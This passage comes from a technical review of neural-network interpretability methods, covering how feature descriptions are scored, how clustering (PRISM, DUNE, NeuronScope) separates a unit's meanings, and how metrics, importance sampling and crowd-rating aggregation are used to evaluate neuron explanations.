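The arithmetic gives the opposite result, with the rarer feature scoring about three times as high. In a batch of 1,000 tokens, the squared activations add up to 50,000 for the first feature (500 × 10²) and 500,000 for the second (50 × 100²), before taking the square root. The rarer feature would score lower only if it fired on fewer than 0.5% of tokens. This score can still filter out very rare spikes, but it helps moderate activations less than the paper suggests.

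In tests on one layer of Pythia-160M, SampledSAE with this score could produce two to three times as many features that fire on more than 10% of tokens. One version also improved probing accuracy with a single feature, reaching 0.743 compared with 0.676 for BatchTopK, but it did slightly worse with ten features (0.856 against 0.876). Its reconstruction error was nearly twice as high, at 4.7% of the variance compared with 2.5%.

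The SampledSAE features were no easier to describe than the BatchTopK features. The average description score was between 0.821 and 0.868 for three versions of SampledSAE, compared with 0.887 for BatchTopK. The SampledSAE features also varied more between random starts. An experiment on artificial data with known concepts could have shown which kinds of feature each method recovers, but SampledSAE trained too poorly for a useful comparison.

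Oozeer and colleagues acknowledge that they neither showed that frequent, moderately active features are interpretable nor compared them directly with rarer, stronger ones. Such a comparison would need to separate how often a feature fires from how strongly it fires. A feature can fire on 10% of tokens and still have a few very strong activations, so its top-activating examples could misrepresent it, as they can for a neuron.

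## Clustering examples to separate several meanings

If two concepts activate a unit equally strongly, their examples will be mixed at every level of its activation range. To separate them, researchers group the examples by content. Most methods collect a pool of inputs that activate the unit, represent each one as a vector, cluster nearby vectors, and describe each cluster separately.

### What the pool and the vector determine

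A cluster can't contain a concept that the pool excludes. Take the constructed unit from earlier, with concept A on 1,000 tokens at activations around 8, concept B on 20,000 tokens around 4, and 200,000 interference firings below 1. Its pool changes with size as follows:

| Pool | A | B | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 20 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Top 1,000 | 91% | 9% | 0% |
| Top 2,000 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
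| Top 21,000 | 5% | 95% | 0.1% |
| All 221,000 firings | 0.5% | 9% | 90.5% |

No clustering algorithm can find B in the top 20 examples. The top 2,000 would be ideal, but the researcher can't know this without already knowing how the unit's concepts are distributed. In the full set of firings, the algorithm would have to separate A from 200 times as many unrelated tokens.

The vector determines which examples count as similar. The "buff" feature that Paulo and colleagues describe fires on "buffer", "buffs" and "Buffy". An embedding of each whole passage would probably put chemistry and television in separate clusters, which suggests several meanings. A vector that represented the spelling of the activating word would put them all in one. (La Rosa and colleagues clustered the activation values themselves, which can't separate concepts of equal strength.)

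Early methods for image networks differed in how they separated a neuron's meanings. According to Bağcı and colleagues, O'Mahony and colleagues (2023) collected the inputs that activated a neuron most strongly and looked for directions in the layer's activation space that match single concepts. PURE (Dreyer and colleagues, 2024), the successor to that method, used k-means to cluster the inputs by circuit, meaning the earlier units that drive the neuron on each input. Neither method changes the network, so the separated meanings exist only in the analysis and nobody can switch one off directly.

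### Clustering passages by topic

PRISM, the method in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025), applies the recipe to language models:

1. Run the model over web text in excerpts of 512 tokens and rank the excerpts by the unit's average activation. Divide the top 1% into 1,000 slices of equal count and take one excerpt from each.
2. Turn every excerpt into a vector with a sentence-embedding model.
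3. Group the vectors into five clusters with k-means.
4. Show Gemini 1.5 Pro the twenty strongest excerpts of each cluster, with the most active tokens marked, and ask for a short description of what they share.

The first step is quantile sampling restricted to the top 1% of excerpts, which affects neurons and learned features differently. A neuron is slightly active almost everywhere, so the excerpts below the cutoff also activate it, though most are unremarkable. A learned feature that fires on 0.018% of tokens, the average for the Gemma Scope transcoder discussed earlier, would fire in only about 9% of excerpts if its firings were scattered at random. The top 1% would then cover roughly the strongest ninth of the excerpts in which it fires.

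Averaging over 512 tokens also favors concepts that recur within a passage. A single activation of 10 in an excerpt with no other activations gives an average of 0.02, while thirty activations of 2 give 0.12. A unit that responds very strongly to a rare word and moderately to recipes would therefore have a pool full of recipes.

PRISM gave several descriptions to a GPT-2 XL neuron that OpenAI had listed as possibly having one meaning. The descriptions include quantities and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and indefinite articles before nouns. These could be separate meanings, or the neuron could respond to "a" or "an" in certain phrases, since "a week" and "an amazing experience" both contain an indefinite article. Testing the same nouns with and without the article would help to decide between these explanations.

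To measure polysemanticity, PRISM embeds the five descriptions and averages the cosine similarity over the ten possible pairs. A low average means the descriptions differ, which the paper takes as a sign of several meanings. The average also depends on how k-means divides the pool of examples. Suppose two descriptions of the same meaning have a similarity of 0.8 and two of different meanings have 0.3. A unit with two meanings then scores 0.6 if four clusters cover one meaning and the fifth covers the other, but 0.5 if three cover one and two cover the other.

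A low average similarity among a neuron's descriptions can also come from poor descriptions. For Llama 3.1 8B, descriptions of the same neuron were often about as similar as descriptions drawn from different neurons. The paper suggests that these neurons respond to more diverse concepts. But the Llama descriptions also did barely better than chance on average in the paper's accuracy test. Many of them may therefore be diverse because they are wrong.

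People have checked the measure only on a small scale. For each of six units, one co-author labeled the five clusters without seeing the model's descriptions, then rated how similar the clusters were. The paper reports a high correlation between these ratings and the automatic score, but one person's ratings of six units are weak evidence.

### The best of five descriptions

The accuracy test works in the opposite direction from detection scoring. For each description, Gemini writes ten matching passages, and the researchers run them through the model along with 1,000 unrelated passages. The score is the AUC, the probability that a passage written for the description has a higher average activation than an unrelated one. The table gives averages over about 60 units per model.

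| Units | PRISM, best of five descriptions | PRISM, average of five | Method with one description |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B neurons | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-2 Small SAE features | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma Scope SAE features | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.58 |

For GPT-2 XL, the single description comes from OpenAI. For the other models, it comes from a method by Gur-Arieh and colleagues (2025) that also uses a unit's effect on the model's output.

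On neurons, PRISM scores much higher than methods that give a single description when only its best description counts, but about the same when its scores are averaged. Choosing the best of five descriptions raises the score even if all five are useless. When the researchers randomly reassigned GPT-2 XL descriptions to neurons as a control, the best of five still scored 0.65, and the average was 0.52. OpenAI's single descriptions, at 0.64, therefore score about as well as the best of five unrelated descriptions.

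It is hard to tell from these numbers how much clustering helps. PRISM's best description beats the best random one by 0.20, so it contains information about the neuron. In a fair comparison, the single-description method would also write five descriptions from its usual examples and keep the best. But even that would test only whether clustering finds one good description, and its purpose is to find several. Counting how many of the five descriptions are accurate and different from each other would be more useful.

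The score of 0.43 for Gemma Scope features is odd, because even useless descriptions should score about 0.5. Ties may partly explain this. As printed, the paper's formula gives no credit when both passages have the same activation, and a learned feature's activation will often be exactly zero on both. If the code follows the formula, the score understates how well the descriptions fit learned features, and the paper's conclusion that neurons are more reliably interpretable than learned features is doubtful.

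The paper also reports results for other pools of excerpts for GPT-2 XL. With the top quarter of excerpts instead of the top 1%, the scores stayed at 0.85 for the best description and 0.65 for the average. With the bottom quarter, they fell to 0.69 and 0.53, almost as low as for random descriptions.

The wider pool may have changed little because the explainer was still given only the twenty strongest excerpts in each cluster. The drop at the bottom is also less informative than it seems. A description scores well if matching text activates the neuron more than random text does, so even an accurate description of excerpts from the bottom quarter should score poorly.

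Running time limits how widely anyone can use PRISM. The method takes about nine minutes per unit on one high-end graphics processor, so describing the 307,200 neurons that OpenAI covered would take more than five years at that rate.

### Clustering by what drives a neuron

A passage embedding comes from a different model than the one under study, so its clusters may reflect distinctions that the studied model doesn't make. DUNE avoids this by clustering the contributions of the previous layer, as PURE did. If w holds a neuron's input weights and q the previous layer's outputs on some input, the contribution vector is

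c = w ⊙ q,

where ⊙ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. The entries of c add up to the neuron's value, apart from a constant.

For example, suppose a neuron has three inputs with weights (2, 2, 1). On a picture of a dog the previous layer outputs (3, 0, 1), and on a picture of a violin it outputs (0, 3, 1). The neuron's value is 7 in both cases, so no sampling scheme based on activation could separate them. The contribution vectors are (6, 0, 1) and (0, 6, 1), whose cosine similarity is only 0.03.

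Bağcı and colleagues rescale all contribution vectors to the same length and cluster them with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense groups and leaves out stray points. HDBSCAN determines the number of clusters, but the researcher has to set the minimum cluster size.

DUNE then splits the neuron into one subunit per cluster. If an input matters clearly more to some clusters than to the rest, only those clusters' subunits get its weight. Otherwise all subunits share the weight equally. In the example, the dog subunit has weights (2, 0, 0.5) and the violin subunit has (0, 2, 0.5). On the dog picture they output 6.5 and 0.5, which add up to the original 7. The subunits' outputs always sum to the original neuron's output, so the split doesn't change what the network computes.

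The method assumes that different concepts reach the neuron through different inputs. But if a unit in the previous layer already responds to both dogs and violins, the two concepts may produce the same contribution vector and end up in one cluster. Conversely, DUNE would split a neuron that only means "dog" in two if the neuron received its input from a snout detector on some images and a tail detector on others.

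The main test used the last layer of DINOv2, an image model, with an average of eight subunits per original unit. Two of the measures are coherence and prediction, both given as percentages in the table. Coherence is the similarity of the 100 images that activate a unit most. Prediction is the correlation between a unit's activation and the presence of one concept across all test images.

| Units | Coherence | Prediction |
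|---|---|---|
| Original units | 36.2 | 10.5 |
| Units split at random | 35.7 | 13.4 |
| Archetypal SAE | 51.6 | 33.0 |
| Matching Pursuit SAE | 56.9 | 31.8 |
| DUNE | 64.9 | 34.1 |
| DUNE with k-means | 52.7 | 35.6 |
| Clusters of raw activation vectors | 80.1 | 25.7 |

Random splitting barely helps, so DUNE's gain doesn't come from having more units. The last row shows that the choice of vector matters a lot. Its directions come from clusters of the layer's own activation vectors, and it has by far the highest coherence but predicts clearly worse than DUNE. As Bağcı and colleagues point out, the coherence measure compares images in the same space in which those clusters were formed, so the high score is expected. The prediction measure is the better guide here because it uses separate image-text models and all test images. On that measure, DUNE beats the best SAE by only about one point.

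An intervention gives stronger evidence that the subunits separate things the model uses separately. Bağcı and colleagues asked LLaVA-OneVision, a model that describes images, whether a picture contained a particular object, and found the subunits that most favored "yes". They then set these subunits to zero and had the model write a caption. When they zeroed every subunit that favored "yes", the object disappeared from 69% of captions, and 56% of the other objects remained. When they zeroed original units in the same way, the object disappeared from only 19% of captions, and 78% of the others remained.

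Results for language models are weaker. In one layer of Gemma 3 270M, descriptions of DUNE subunits scored 75.9 on average, those of the original neurons 62.1, and those of a BatchTopK SAE 80.7. In another test, a judge had to pick the one passage out of five that didn't activate the unit. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time, and the judge was right 20.8% of the time for DUNE subunits, 20.3% for the original neurons and 27.8% for the SAE.

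The judge did much better on this test when only activations above 75% of the unit's maximum counted. DUNE then scored 38.3%, still behind the SAE's 42.6%. This is probably because subunits keep a share of every weight that no cluster clearly needs, so each still responds weakly to text that activates the other subunits. Clustering has separated the meanings near each subunit's maximum activation, but they remain mixed at lower activations.

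### Clustering pieces of an explanation

A third option is to describe the examples first and cluster the descriptions afterward. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) searches chat logs and web pages for the text that activates a neuron most. GPT-4o writes broad explanations of these examples, then splits the explanations into single conditions of the form "This neuron activates when …". The method embeds the conditions and clusters them with HDBSCAN, requiring at least two conditions per cluster. The condition nearest the center of each cluster becomes that cluster's description.

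A loop then refines each description in up to five rounds. In each round, GPT-4o receives the earlier versions with their simulation scores and proposes eight new ones, and the loop keeps the best.

Liu and colleagues tested four layers in each of three models, with 200 neurons per layer. They chose the neurons that were active most often, which may well have more varied meanings than most neurons.

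| Model | Descriptions per neuron | Score before refinement | Score after refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.5–5.5 | 0.33–0.46 | 0.39–0.52 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.2–2.5 | 0.45–0.60 | 0.55–0.66 |
| Qwen3 4B | 2.3–2.4 | 0.46–0.49 | 0.56–0.59 |

Both versions use the same clusters, so comparing them measures the effect of refinement but not of clustering. The gains from refinement, between 0.05 and 0.10, may also be too high. If the reported scores come from the same texts that the loop used to choose among candidates, some of the improvement is luck. The best of eight equally good candidates will score about 1.4 standard deviations of the noise above their average, or 0.07 if that standard deviation is 0.05.

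When a method clusters sentences instead of examples, the number of meanings it finds depends on how the explainer writes. One Llama neuron fires on the names of American college towns. An existing method that writes one description per neuron captured this as specific U.S. cities, often near a mention of a university. NeuronScope produced three descriptions: the word "Rolla" (a town in Missouri), towns linked to notable institutions, and any town in the world. These describe one theme at three levels of generality, so it would be a mistake to count them as three meanings.

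The method can also lose meanings between the raw explanations and the final descriptions. In the paper's worked example, the first raw explanation for another Llama neuron is about words like "Calculate" and "Compute". None of the six final descriptions mentions calculation, while at least two are about comments in code. HDBSCAN discards points that don't belong to a dense group, so a meaning that appears only briefly in the explainer's output may have too few similar sentences to form one.

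### Counting clusters and counting meanings

The number of clusters each of the three methods finds depends strongly on its settings, so it may not match the number of meanings.

| Method | Pool | What the vectors represent | Limit on the clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,000 excerpts from the top 1% | Whole passages | Exactly five |
| DUNE, main image test | Top 400,000 image tokens | Contributions from the previous layer | At least 1,000 members each |
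| NeuronScope | Text with the highest activations | Conditions written by GPT-4o | At least two conditions each |

PRISM is the simplest case, because it uses k-means with five clusters for every pool. A unit with one meaning therefore gets split, and a unit with eight has some of them merged. The paper argues that the splits do little harm, since readers can recognize them from the similar descriptions. One of its examples supports this, since nearly all the descriptions mention units of time. Merged meanings are harder to detect this way. If two rare meanings share a cluster, the explainer has to identify both, but it is instructed to look for a common pattern. The paper leaves the effect of changing the number of clusters to future work.

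HDBSCAN doesn't require the number of clusters to be set in advance, but the result depends largely on the pool size and the minimum cluster size. For example, two DUNE configurations for DINOv2 both require at least 1,000 members per cluster. With a pool of 60,000 tokens, DUNE split 673 of the layer's 768 units and produced an average of about four subunits per original unit. With a pool of 400,000, it produced about eight.

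Bağcı and colleagues kept two random tokens from each of roughly 1.28 million training images, so these pools are about the top 2% and the top 16% of those tokens. The doubling in the number of subunits could mean that many units have further meanings at moderate activations, or it could be an effect of the minimum cluster size. A concept must make up 1.7% of the smaller pool to form a cluster but only 0.25% of the larger one, so a cluster for dogs could split into breeds merely because each breed now has 1,000 examples.

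One could separate these explanations by raising the minimum in proportion to the pool, to about 6,700. If the number of subunits still grew, the larger pool would probably be adding new concepts.

To compare DUNE with SAEs of a given size, the researchers adjust the pool or the minimum until the number of subunits roughly matches. In the Gemma test, they aimed for about 25 subunits per neuron because the published dictionaries were about that large. The three neurons they show in detail have 24, 19 and 24 subunits. A single description of one of the neurons with 24 scored 0.93, so that neuron probably has far fewer than 24 unrelated meanings.

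The quality measures don't give a single best number either. With the pool of 60,000, lowering the minimum cluster size from 1,000 to 100 raised the prediction score from 28.6 to 35.6 but lowered coherence from 62.7 to 58.0. The smaller minimum is therefore better for predicting activations, while the larger one gives cleaner top images.

A measure of polysemanticity that always divides the examples has the same weakness as a fixed number of clusters. Bağcı and colleagues split a unit's 30 strongest images into two groups and take 1 minus the similarity of the groups' centers. The original DINOv2 units scored 23.5%, and even the best of the learned dictionaries scored 15.0%. Clustering produces some difference between the two groups even if a unit has only one meaning, so the measure is useful for comparing methods but can't show that a given unit has two meanings.

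After clustering, a researcher can test whether two clusters really differ. The sort evaluation that Shabalin and Piotrowski use to compare two units would also work on two clusters of one unit. If k-means has split a uniform group at an arbitrary place, the judge should do little better than chance.

A high score would rule out an arbitrary division between clusters, but it wouldn't prove that the unit has two meanings. A judge could easily separate examples about chemical buffers from examples about Buffy, even though the "buff" feature may respond only to those four letters.

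A sort evaluation also can't reveal a concept that has no examples in the pool. To check for missing concepts, a researcher can take activating examples from below the pool's cutoff and measure how far each is from the nearest cluster. If many are far from every cluster but similar to each other, the pool was too narrow. If the distant examples also differ from each other, they are probably interference, and a larger pool would add mostly noise.

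### Decomposing all activations at once

Clustering treats one unit at a time and needs a pool. A singular value decomposition (SVD) of the whole activation matrix needs neither. Let X have a row for each input and a column for each unit, with each column's average subtracted. SVD writes it as

X = UΣVᵀ.

The columns of V are perpendicular directions in activation space, ordered by how much of the variation in X they explain. Σ gives the size of the variation along each direction, and U gives how strongly each input follows each direction. All inputs affect the result, but those with large activations affect it most because the variation is a sum of squares.

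This is principal component analysis (PCA) when applied to centered activations, and Bağcı and colleagues included it as a baseline for DINOv2. With the 192 largest components, coherence was 33.0 and prediction 14.5, compared with 36.2 and 10.5 for the original units. With all 768, coherence was 23.4 and prediction 9.1, both worse than for the original units. The 192 components did better when vision-language models compared pairs of units for coherence. The models chose them in 54% of comparisons, against 43% for the original units and 67% for DUNE.

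PCA has trouble with superposition because its directions must be perpendicular and can't outnumber the units. If two independent concepts have equal variance and their directions are 60° apart, the first component points along the sum of the two directions and explains 75% of the variance, while the second points along their difference. Inputs with either concept score high on the first component, so its top examples mix both. On the second component, inputs with one concept are at the positive end and inputs with the other are at the negative end.

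Other ways of factoring the matrix don't require the directions to be perpendicular. Semi-NMF requires only that each input's amounts of the directions be non-negative. It scored 51.2 for coherence and 25.7 for prediction, and the judges preferred its units in 78% of comparisons, more than for any other method. But it reproduced only 57% of the variance in the original activations, and replacing those activations with its reconstructions lowered the model's classification accuracy from 84.3% to 78.3%.

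## Choosing test inputs to score a description

A common way to check a neuron's description is to show people the inputs that activate the neuron most and ask whether the description fits them. The share that fits estimates recall, but only for the strongest activations. It doesn't measure precision, because the test leaves out inputs that fit the description but don't activate the neuron.

### How "animal" can score perfectly on a dog neuron

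Suppose a collection of 10,000 images contains 100 dogs and 900 other animals, and a neuron is active only on the dogs. Its fifteen strongest images all show dogs, so raters will agree that both "dog" and "animal" fit every one of them. Yet 90% of the animals in the collection don't activate the neuron.

The next table shows how three descriptions score on all 10,000 images when the neuron is treated as either on or off. Accuracy is the share of images that a description classifies correctly. Balanced accuracy is the average of its accuracy on the active images and its accuracy on the inactive ones. IoU is the number of images that both fit the description and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do at least one.

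| Measure | "Spaniel" | "Dog" | "Animal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 20% | 100% | 100% |
| Precision | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| Accuracy | 99.2% | 100% | 91.0% |
| Balanced accuracy | 60.0% | 100% | 95.5% |
| IoU | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Correlation | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

Recall is the same for "dog" and "animal", and precision is the same for "dog" and "spaniel". "Spaniel" has almost perfect accuracy because most images show no dog. "Animal" does nearly as well as "dog" on balanced accuracy because most of the inactive images show no animal. Only IoU and correlation clearly favor "dog" over both alternatives.

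### Sanity checks for the metrics

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, made this kind of comparison systematic. They wrote 18 metrics as functions of the same two lists: the unit's activation on every input, and how well each input fits the description. They then took the labels for a unit's correct description and damaged them in two ways:

- The missing labels test removes half of the labels at random, which imitates a description that is too narrow.
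- The extra labels test doubles the number of labels by adding them to random inputs, which imitates a description that is too broad.

A useful metric should fall both times. To pass, a metric had to fall by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90% of units in each test. This applied both to real units from vision and language models and to simulated units. The table shows how often some of the metrics fell for the real units.

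| Metric | Missing labels | Extra labels | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | No |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | No |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | No |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% | No |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% | No |
| Correlation, top and random inputs | 87.8% | 60.3% | No |
| Correlation, all inputs | 99.4% | 99.9% | Yes |
| F1 score | 93.7% | 99.8% | Yes |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | Yes |

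AUC here is the probability that an activating input fits the description better than an inactive one. The F1 score combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R). Cosine similarity and the area under the precision–recall curve also passed.

Most failures come from units that rarely fire. If a unit is active on a share p of inputs, doubling the number of positive labels adds false matches on another share p, which lowers balanced accuracy by p/(2(1 − p)). The drop is 0.056 when p = 10%, but 0.00005 when p = 0.01%, a typical rate for a learned feature. The detection test of Paulo and colleagues measures a form of balanced accuracy, because it uses equal numbers of activating and random inactive passages. For sparse features, it therefore barely lowers the score of a description that matches twice as much text as it should.

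Correlation passes when it is computed on all inputs, but fails on the mixture of top and random inputs that OpenAI's 2023 study made popular. In the dog example, if the sample contains the 25 images with the strongest activations and 25 random ones, of which two show other animals and none shows a dog, the correlation for "animal" is 0.92 instead of 0.30. Oikarinen and colleagues think this bias explains why Huang and colleagues found low F1 scores for descriptions that had very high simulation scores.

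Tests that generate new inputs from the description have the opposite bias. If a language model writes ten passages about spaniels and all of them activate the dog neuron, the description "spaniel" scores well. The accuracy test in PRISM works this way, so it can't penalize a description for covering only one of a neuron's meanings.

Passing both checks doesn't prove that a metric is good, so Oikarinen and colleagues also tested the metrics on units with known functions, such as the final-layer neurons of an image classifier, each of which represents one class. They scored every unit against every description and measured how consistently the correct pairings scored higher than the incorrect ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect and chance is near 0, correlation scored 0.88, recall 0.67, and correlation on top and random inputs 0.66.

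The last comparison is slightly unfair, because the top-and-random version used only 50 inputs per unit. Some of its errors presumably come from the small sample and would affect any metric. But 50 inputs drawn uniformly would often include none that activate the unit, so dropping the top inputs isn't practical.

### Predicting activations without a description

Some experiments with people leave out the description. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes one by Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), who showed people the images that activated a unit most and least, then asked them to predict whether another image activated it strongly.

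Having a person predict a unit's activations from examples tests the unit more directly than scoring a description does, because the person has to find the pattern but doesn't have to put it into words. Paulo and Belrose (2026) point out in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* that description scores make it hard to separate how interpretable a unit is from how well someone described it.

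The result still depends on which images the test uses. For the constructed unit with concepts A and B, the strongest examples are all A. Someone who has learned "A" from them will almost always choose correctly between another top example and an inactive one. If the activating example is instead drawn at random from the unit's 21,000 meaningful firings, it contains A only 4.8% of the time. Otherwise the person has to guess, so the expected accuracy is 0.048 + 0.952/2, or about 52%. High accuracy on extreme images is good evidence that a unit's strongest activating images share a recognizable theme, but accuracy could be very different on less extreme images.

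Choosing between an activating and an inactive image is also close to measuring AUC, which failed the extra labels test. A person who had learned "animal" instead of "dog" would choose correctly 95.5% of the time on pairs from the collection of 10,000 images.

### Estimating a correlation from few images

Correlation over the whole dataset avoids these problems, but somebody has to label every image. *Beyond Top Activations* uses a dataset of 50,000 images. With three ratings per image at $0.004 per rating, scoring one description of one neuron would cost $600. The paper reduces this cost with importance sampling, which selects the images that affect the correlation most and then corrects for the selection.

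If aᵢ is the neuron's activation on image i, and cᵢ says whether the concept is present, the correlation over N images is an average:

ρ = (1/N) Σ hᵢ, where hᵢ = [(aᵢ − μ_a)/σ_a] × [(cᵢ − μ_c)/σ_c].

Here μ and σ are means and standard deviations. Averaging hᵢ over a uniform sample of images gives an estimate of ρ, but this works badly for rare concepts. If 50 of the 50,000 images contain the concept, a uniform sample of 180 has an 84% chance of containing none of them.

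Suppose we instead draw image i with probability qᵢ. Its probability under uniform sampling is pᵢ = 1/N, so we give it the weight wᵢ = pᵢ/qᵢ and estimate

ρ̂ = (1/n) Σ wᵢhᵢ.

An image that comes up ten times as often as under uniform sampling counts for a tenth as much, so the average stays correct for any choice of q that gives every relevant image a chance. The variance does depend on q. With n draws, it is

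(1/n) [Σ pᵢ²hᵢ²/qᵢ − ρ²],

and it is smallest when qᵢ is proportional to |hᵢ|. Under uniform sampling, nearly every draw contributes almost nothing and an occasional one contributes a huge amount, so the estimate depends on how many of the rare images happen to appear. When qᵢ is proportional to |hᵢ|, every draw has a weighted value of the same size and only its sign can vary.

The difficulty is that hᵢ depends on the labels cᵢ, which are what the raters are supposed to provide. The paper uses the image–text model SigLIP to guess them and samples from

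q = 0.8 q_SigLIP + 0.2 p.

The uniform part gives every image a chance of being drawn and keeps all weights at 5 or below. Without it, an image with an inaccurate SigLIP score might be drawn very rarely but have a very large weight.

The next table applies this to the description "animal" for the dog neuron, with 180 draws and a guide model that makes no mistakes.

| Images | Share of collection | Uniform sample | Guided sample | Weight |
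|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 1% | 1.8 | 121 | 0.015 |
| Other animals | 9% | 16 | 14 | 1.14 |
| Everything else | 90% | 162 | 45 | 3.6 |

The true correlation is 0.30. The standard error of the estimate is 0.22 with the uniform sample and 0.017 with the guided sample. Animals make up three quarters of the guided sample, but weighting returns them to their correct share of 10%. Top-and-random sampling also overrepresents strong activations, but it doesn't correct for this because it counts every example equally.

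The gains are smaller in practice because SigLIP makes mistakes and the concept's mean and standard deviation are also unknown. The paper estimates both from the weighted sample, and dividing by an estimated standard deviation makes the final correlation only approximately unbiased. *Beyond Top Activations* reports that guided sampling reaches the same accuracy with about one-thirteenth as many images.

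How much the guide helps depends on how well it recognizes the concept. The table groups ResNet-50 neurons by SigLIP's AUC for detecting the concept. The error is the average gap between the true correlation and the estimate from 180 images, as a share of the true correlation.

| SigLIP's AUC | Neurons | Error, uniform | Error, guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.6 | 217 | 27% | 27% |
| 0.6–0.8 | 209 | 41% | 35% |
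| 0.8–0.95 | 204 | 45% | 30% |
| 0.95–0.99 | 359 | 51% | 21% |
| Above 0.99 | 1,059 | 68% | 9% |

A poor guide model does no harm here, but it doesn't help either. When no guide model is available, the sampling can use activations alone. The best version that *Beyond Top Activations* tested draws each image with probability proportional to the squared distance of its activation from the mean, again mixed with 20% uniform draws. This worked much better than uniform sampling but worse than using SigLIP as the guide.

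Activation-guided sampling is particularly weak at testing descriptions that are too broad. It is no more likely to choose a cat than a teapot when both leave the dog neuron inactive. SigLIP would recognize the cat as an animal and make it about three times as likely as the teapot to appear, even with the uniform draws mixed in.

### Combining unreliable ratings

Raters also make mistakes. In the paper, raters recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, disagreed with the dataset's labels about 23% of the time. At that rate, one rater who labeled all 50,000 images for a concept present in 50 would correctly mark about 38 of those 50 and add about 11,500 false matches. A majority vote of three raters would still leave about 6,700 false matches.

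The paper's alternative, Bayesian rating aggregation, replaces the vote with a probability. If k of m raters say that the concept is present, each errs with probability η, and β is the probability of the concept before anyone rates the image, then

P(present) = β(1 − η)ᵏηᵐ⁻ᵏ / [β(1 − η)ᵏηᵐ⁻ᵏ + (1 − β)ηᵏ(1 − η)ᵐ⁻ᵏ].

The starting probability β can either be the same for every image, which the paper sets at 5%, or come from SigLIP. Suppose two of three raters say yes and η is 23%. A majority vote would count the concept as present. The formula gives a probability of 15% if β is 5%, and 97% if β is 90%, based on SigLIP. If all three raters say yes and β is 5%, the probability is still only 66%.

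Rating errors matter more with importance sampling, because an image without the concept often has a large weight, so wrongly rating it as a match can greatly distort the score. In simulations, guided sampling and Bayesian aggregation worked far better together than either did alone. Aggregation reduced the number of ratings needed per image by a factor of about 3, which brought the combined reduction to a factor of about 40.

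These factors depend on the test conditions. In the 2025 version, Oikarinen and colleagues measured an error rate of 13% on five neurons with clear concepts such as "lizard", and estimated a combined saving of about 150 times. The newer validation used ten neurons, 600 images for each and nine raters per image. Part of the 23% may also come from the dataset's labels, which are sometimes wrong or ambiguous, according to the paper.

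The formula assumes that all images are equally hard. A version with a separate error rate for each image and concept did slightly worse, possibly because nine ratings are too few to estimate such rates.

### Which descriptions scored best

The main study in *Beyond Top Activations* covered 100 neurons in the last block of ResNet-50 and 100 MLP neurons in the last layer of the image transformer ViT-B/16. An automated comparison narrowed eight description methods to five. For each description, three raters judged each of 180 images. Rating the 1,000 descriptions cost $2,160, compared with about $90,000 for uniform sampling and majority votes.

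The raters were in the United States and had more than 10,000 approved tasks, with an approval rate above 98%. In each task, they saw a description and fifteen images and selected the images that fit the description. They earned $0.05 per task, which took about 15 seconds.

The table gives the average correlations, first with SigLIP supplying the starting probabilities and then with a fixed 5%.

| Method | How it finds a description | ResNet-50, SigLIP | ResNet-50, fixed | ViT, SigLIP | ViT, fixed |
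|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear explanation, one concept | Predicts activations on all images | 0.180 | 0.126 | 0.245 | 0.102 |
| CLIP-Dissect | Matches concepts to the strongest images | 0.136 | 0.102 | 0.157 | 0.093 |
| INVERT | Maximizes AUC over class labels | 0.147 | 0.098 | 0.117 | 0.064 |
| MAIA | Language-model agent studies top images and tests new ones | 0.099 | 0.088 | 0.126 | 0.056 |
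| Describe-and-Dissect | Language and vision models describe top images | 0.118 | 0.101 | 0.090 | 0.069 |

Linear explanations rank first in every column. Their lead over every other method is statistically significant with the SigLIP probabilities (p < 0.01), but their lead over CLIP-Dissect is not significant with the fixed probability (p = 0.06 for ResNet-50 and 0.43 for ViT). This difference is a concern because a SigLIP model also chose the concepts for the linear explanations. Replacing the starting probabilities with those of SigLIP 2 didn't change the ranking much, but the two models are closely related.

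The paper suggests that linear explanations did best because they were the only method optimized for the whole activation range. That may be part of the reason, but INVERT's AUC also uses activations from the whole dataset. Linear explanations also have an advantage because they optimize nearly the same quantity that the study measures. The result is better evidence against describing neurons from top images than for any single account of why linear explanations did best.

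*Beyond Top Activations* also tested descriptions without using correlation. For each class in a new dataset, it picked the ResNet-50 neuron whose description was closest to the class name and measured how well that neuron detected the class. On CIFAR-10, Linear explanations had an average AUC of 0.787 and CLIP-Dissect had 0.763. On the scene dataset Places365, the two were nearly equal, at 0.727 and 0.726 respectively.

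MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect did poorly even though they can write much more detailed descriptions. The paper attributes this to the uneven quality of their output and to their focus on strongly activating images, which makes the descriptions too specific. It suggests that both methods might do better on learned features. The paper's raters may also have favored simple descriptions, because few of them would have had specialist knowledge.

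For small budgets, human ratings may not be worth paying for. SigLIP alone was about as accurate as SigLIP combined with 100 human ratings per description, or as 800 human ratings without SigLIP. The paper recommends using human ratings alone only above about 1,000 per description. Its own study used 540, which is in the range where it recommends combining human ratings with SigLIP.

### Inactive inputs that resemble active ones

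In the image collection, 9% of the images that don't activate the dog neuron show other animals, so a modest random sample would show that "animal" is too broad. Learned features in language models are harder to test. Suppose a feature fires on one passage in 10,000 and its description fits one passage in 200. The description's precision is at most 2%, yet there is a 78% chance that none of 50 random inactive passages will fit it. The judge can then reject all 50, and the description will appear to have no false matches.

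Some features are too rare to test. Van der Ben and colleagues note a small selection bias because the corpus determines which features they can score.

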